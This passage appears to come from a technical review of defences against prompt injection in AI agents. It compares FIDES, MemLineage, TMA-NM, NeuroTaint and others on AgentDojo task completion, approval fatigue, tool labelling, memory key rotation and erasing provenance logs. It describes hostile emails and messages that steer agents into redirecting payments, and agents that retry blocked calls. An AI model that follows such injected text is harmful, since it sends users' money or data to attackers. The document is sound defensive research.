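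This table gives the percentage of tasks finished, except in the last column. For that column, Costa and colleagues worked out by hand the percentage of tasks whose steps don't depend on what untrusted text says. The tested version of FIDES should be able to finish those tasks if its model makes no mistakes.

| Model and setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Possible with a perfect model |
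|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, office workspace | 70 | 48 | 65 | 95 |
| o1, travel | 82 | 75 | 68 | 90 |
| o1, banking | 96 | 38 | 56 | 56 |
| o1, Slack | 88 | 17 | 54 | 57 |
| o1, average | 84 | 44 | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-4o, average | 84 | 42 | 50 | 75 |

Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better in the workspace and travel settings. Many of GPT-4o's failures were simple mistakes, such as confusing the names of variables or opening data it didn't need. In banking and Slack, o1 was already at or near the limit set by the rules, so a better model would help little unless the developer relaxed them, for example by letting a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text decide whether the agent acts.

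The ordinary agent with checks beats FIDES on travel tasks because the rules allow many travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. FIDES therefore gains little by hiding that text in variables, which its model still has to handle.

Some of these successes are also luck. Costa and colleagues tested a version in which the agent cannot read any untrusted text. It still finished about 46% of tasks with GPT-4o and about 20% with o1. Some of the GPT-4o successes were guesses, such as recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings. AgentDojo also counts a few tasks as finished when the agent correctly does nothing.

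Attacks also lowered the share of tasks that the ordinary GPT-4o agent finished, from 84% to 72%, while FIDES with checks finished 50% with or without attacks. The more often an agent meets hostile text, the fewer finished tasks it gives up by using FIDES with checks.

Sharma ran 80 trials on ordinary questions across four configurations. If each configuration got 20 questions, SMSR's fall from 90% to 85% is a difference of one correct answer, from 18 to 17.

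Louck tested TMA-NM without the rule that lets two independent trusted sources confirm a value from outside. Attacks still failed, but the share of tasks finished fell from 96% to 77%. The lost tasks were legitimate actions based on outside information, such as paying an account that first appeared in a supplier's message. The size of the drop depends on how many such cases Louck wrote, and a company whose records rarely confirm one another would benefit less from the rule. Using a model to filter suspicious memories instead left 93% of tasks finished on average, but only 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

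### What happens after a refusal?

Refusing a hostile payment still leaves the user's real bill unpaid. *MemLineage* compares three ways its gate can respond on the six AgentDojo banking cases: refusing the call, removing the untrusted text and retrying, and replacing the bad argument. With no defence, an ordinary agent and one set up to trust tool results each finished two of the six user tasks.

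| Response | Ordinary agent: tasks finished | Ordinary agent: calls refused | More trusting agent: tasks finished | More trusting agent: calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 or 2 of 6, as the paper gives both | Not given | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove and retry | 4 of 6 | 31 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Repair | 5 of 6 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Removing the text and retrying blocked the attacker, but the agent often requested the same payment again, about five times per task. Repair avoided most of these repeat requests because it changed only the bad argument.

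A real company would have to take the trusted values for repair from sources such as a contact list or a register of approved web addresses, as *MemLineage* suggests, rather than from the benchmark's answer key. Somebody would have to connect and label these sources. Repair can also be wrong. If a supplier really has changed its bank account and says so by email, the gate would put the old account back. The gate records the value it rejected, so the user could at least find out why the payment went to the old account.

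A scripted test included 13 legitimate actions, each with untrusted text in the agent's context. A simple rule that blocks every sensitive action after the agent has read such text let none of them finish. Checking each argument separately, and repairing it where possible, let nine finish and let through none of the attacker's values.

### Who labels the tools?

Costa and colleagues assigned rules to 27 AgentDojo tools by hand. Twenty-one of them, including those for payments and password changes, can run only if the decision to call them is trusted. Five tools that send messages or write to calendars and files can also run after an untrusted decision, provided everyone who will receive the information is already allowed to read it and the text contains no untrusted link. The remaining tool, which adds people to a calendar event, must meet both conditions.

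Labelling the data takes more work than writing the rules. Costa and colleagues wrapped the tools in code that labels each result as it arrives, and some of this code works for many tools. But a label can be wrong even when the code works correctly. For example, if somebody has forwarded an email to the whole company, its list of permitted readers may be too short. A developer could save effort by marking documents as trusted once a prompt-injection detector has cleared them, but the security guarantee would then depend on a detector that sometimes misses attacks.

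Rules for individual arguments are even more detailed. In *MemLineage*, the developer lists which kinds of source may supply each important argument, such as the recipient of a payment. NeuroTaint starts from a default list of untrusted sources and sensitive tools, which users can extend. Automatic labelling like PACT's reduces the work but makes enough mistakes that somebody still has to review the labels. A company can give this review to its security staff, but somebody who installs a tool at home will probably accept the labels that come with it.

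### How many confirmations a day?

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, the program can ask the user to approve it. The AgentDojo results for o1 allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. Suppose an office worker gives an agent 40 tasks a day, 30 like those in the workspace setting and 10 like those in Slack. Suppose also that every task lost to the policy checks leads to one request for approval:

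share of tasks needing approval = (finished without checks − finished with checks) / finished without checks

For an ordinary agent with checks, this share is 31% in the workspace and 80% in Slack. For FIDES, it is 17% and 31%.

ordinary agent: 30 × 0.31 + 10 × 0.80 ≈ 17 approvals a day

FIDES: 30 × 0.17 + 10 × 0.31 ≈ 8 approvals a day

If each approval takes 20 seconds, the user would spend about six minutes a day on approvals with the ordinary agent and under three with FIDES. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because real tasks may involve several sensitive actions and a company can relax rules that interrupt people too often. Retries matter even more. If the agent made five blocked calls per task, as in the banking test, and the program requested approval for each one, eight requests would become 40.

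Attention is a bigger problem than time. Costa and colleagues warn that approval requests can cause confirmation fatigue and leave users open to manipulation. Eight requests a day comes to about 1,760 in a year of 220 working days. If one of them is an attack, the user will probably have approved hundreds of harmless requests before it appears. A user who reads only one request in five has about a 20% chance of reading the malicious one, unless something about it stands out.

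The safest approvals tend to require the most requests. A TMA-NM approval covers only one exact action, so if the agent changes the amount of a payment before making it, it has to ask again. A broader approval, such as permission to reply to anyone in the company directory, would save many requests, but a hostile email could then make the agent send something harmful to a colleague.

Requiring more trusted sources to confirm a value also makes more work for the user. In Louck's tests, actions with two supporting sources went ahead automatically when the rule required two, but all needed the user's approval when it required three. The attacks failed under both rules, so the stricter one would help only if attackers could control two of the sources.

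Auditing after the event also takes people's time. If Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint raised 886 warnings in 10,000 tasks, most of them false alarms, a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 30 hours.

### Memories lost when keys change

Because Sharma's service rejects memories signed with an old key, an agent whose key is replaced every 90 days would have, on average, about 45 days of memories available. A user who mentioned an allergy once would have to mention it again within three months. If the key were replaced weekly, the agent would lose every memory within a week.

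The service could instead check each memory with the old key and sign it again with the new one. At around a microsecond per operation, a million entries would need a few seconds of cryptography, though reading and rewriting the database would take longer. But if the old key has leaked, the service would also re-sign any forgeries already in the store. If it knows when the key leaked, it could avoid this by re-signing only entries that appear in a copy of the log from before then.

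### Deleting what the log remembers

An authorship log can reveal a lot about an agent's users. NeuroTaint works from the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, every tool call and everything that enters or leaves memory. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, those records include a patient's lung cancer diagnosis. A company that keeps such logs has a second copy of its most sensitive data, all in one place. Even a derivation graph that leaves out the text could show that an employee's note about leaving came from a recruiter's email.

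Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, which can conflict with keeping a log that nobody can change. *MemLineage* partly avoids this conflict because its log holds only a hash of each entry's identifier and signature, so the program can erase the text from the memory store and leave the log intact. The hash reveals almost nothing, since the signed record includes a random number that an outsider can't guess.

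The rest of the entry's record is riskier because it includes a plain hash of the original source. If the source was a short message giving a four-digit door code, anyone with an old copy of the record could try all 10,000 codes and see which one produces the same hash. The program therefore has to delete the text, this record and any summaries that repeat the code. A carelessly worded reason in the log's deletion marker could also reveal what the user wanted to remove.

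Deletion is harder in PoEM because each event's code depends on the one before. Removing an event from the middle breaks the chain, and the agent then has to repeat every safety check it would otherwise have skipped. The program has the key and could recompute the later codes, but an auditor with a copy of the old codes couldn't tell this from tampering. Deleting events would save little storage, since 100,000 of them take up only about 21 megabytes.

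*MemLineage* allows an entry's content to be encrypted, in which case the signature covers the encrypted text. If the program gives each entry its own encryption key, it can destroy that key when the user asks for deletion. The signature and the log can still be verified, but nobody can read the entry or its copies in old backups. That includes an investigator who later needs to know what instructions the entry contained.
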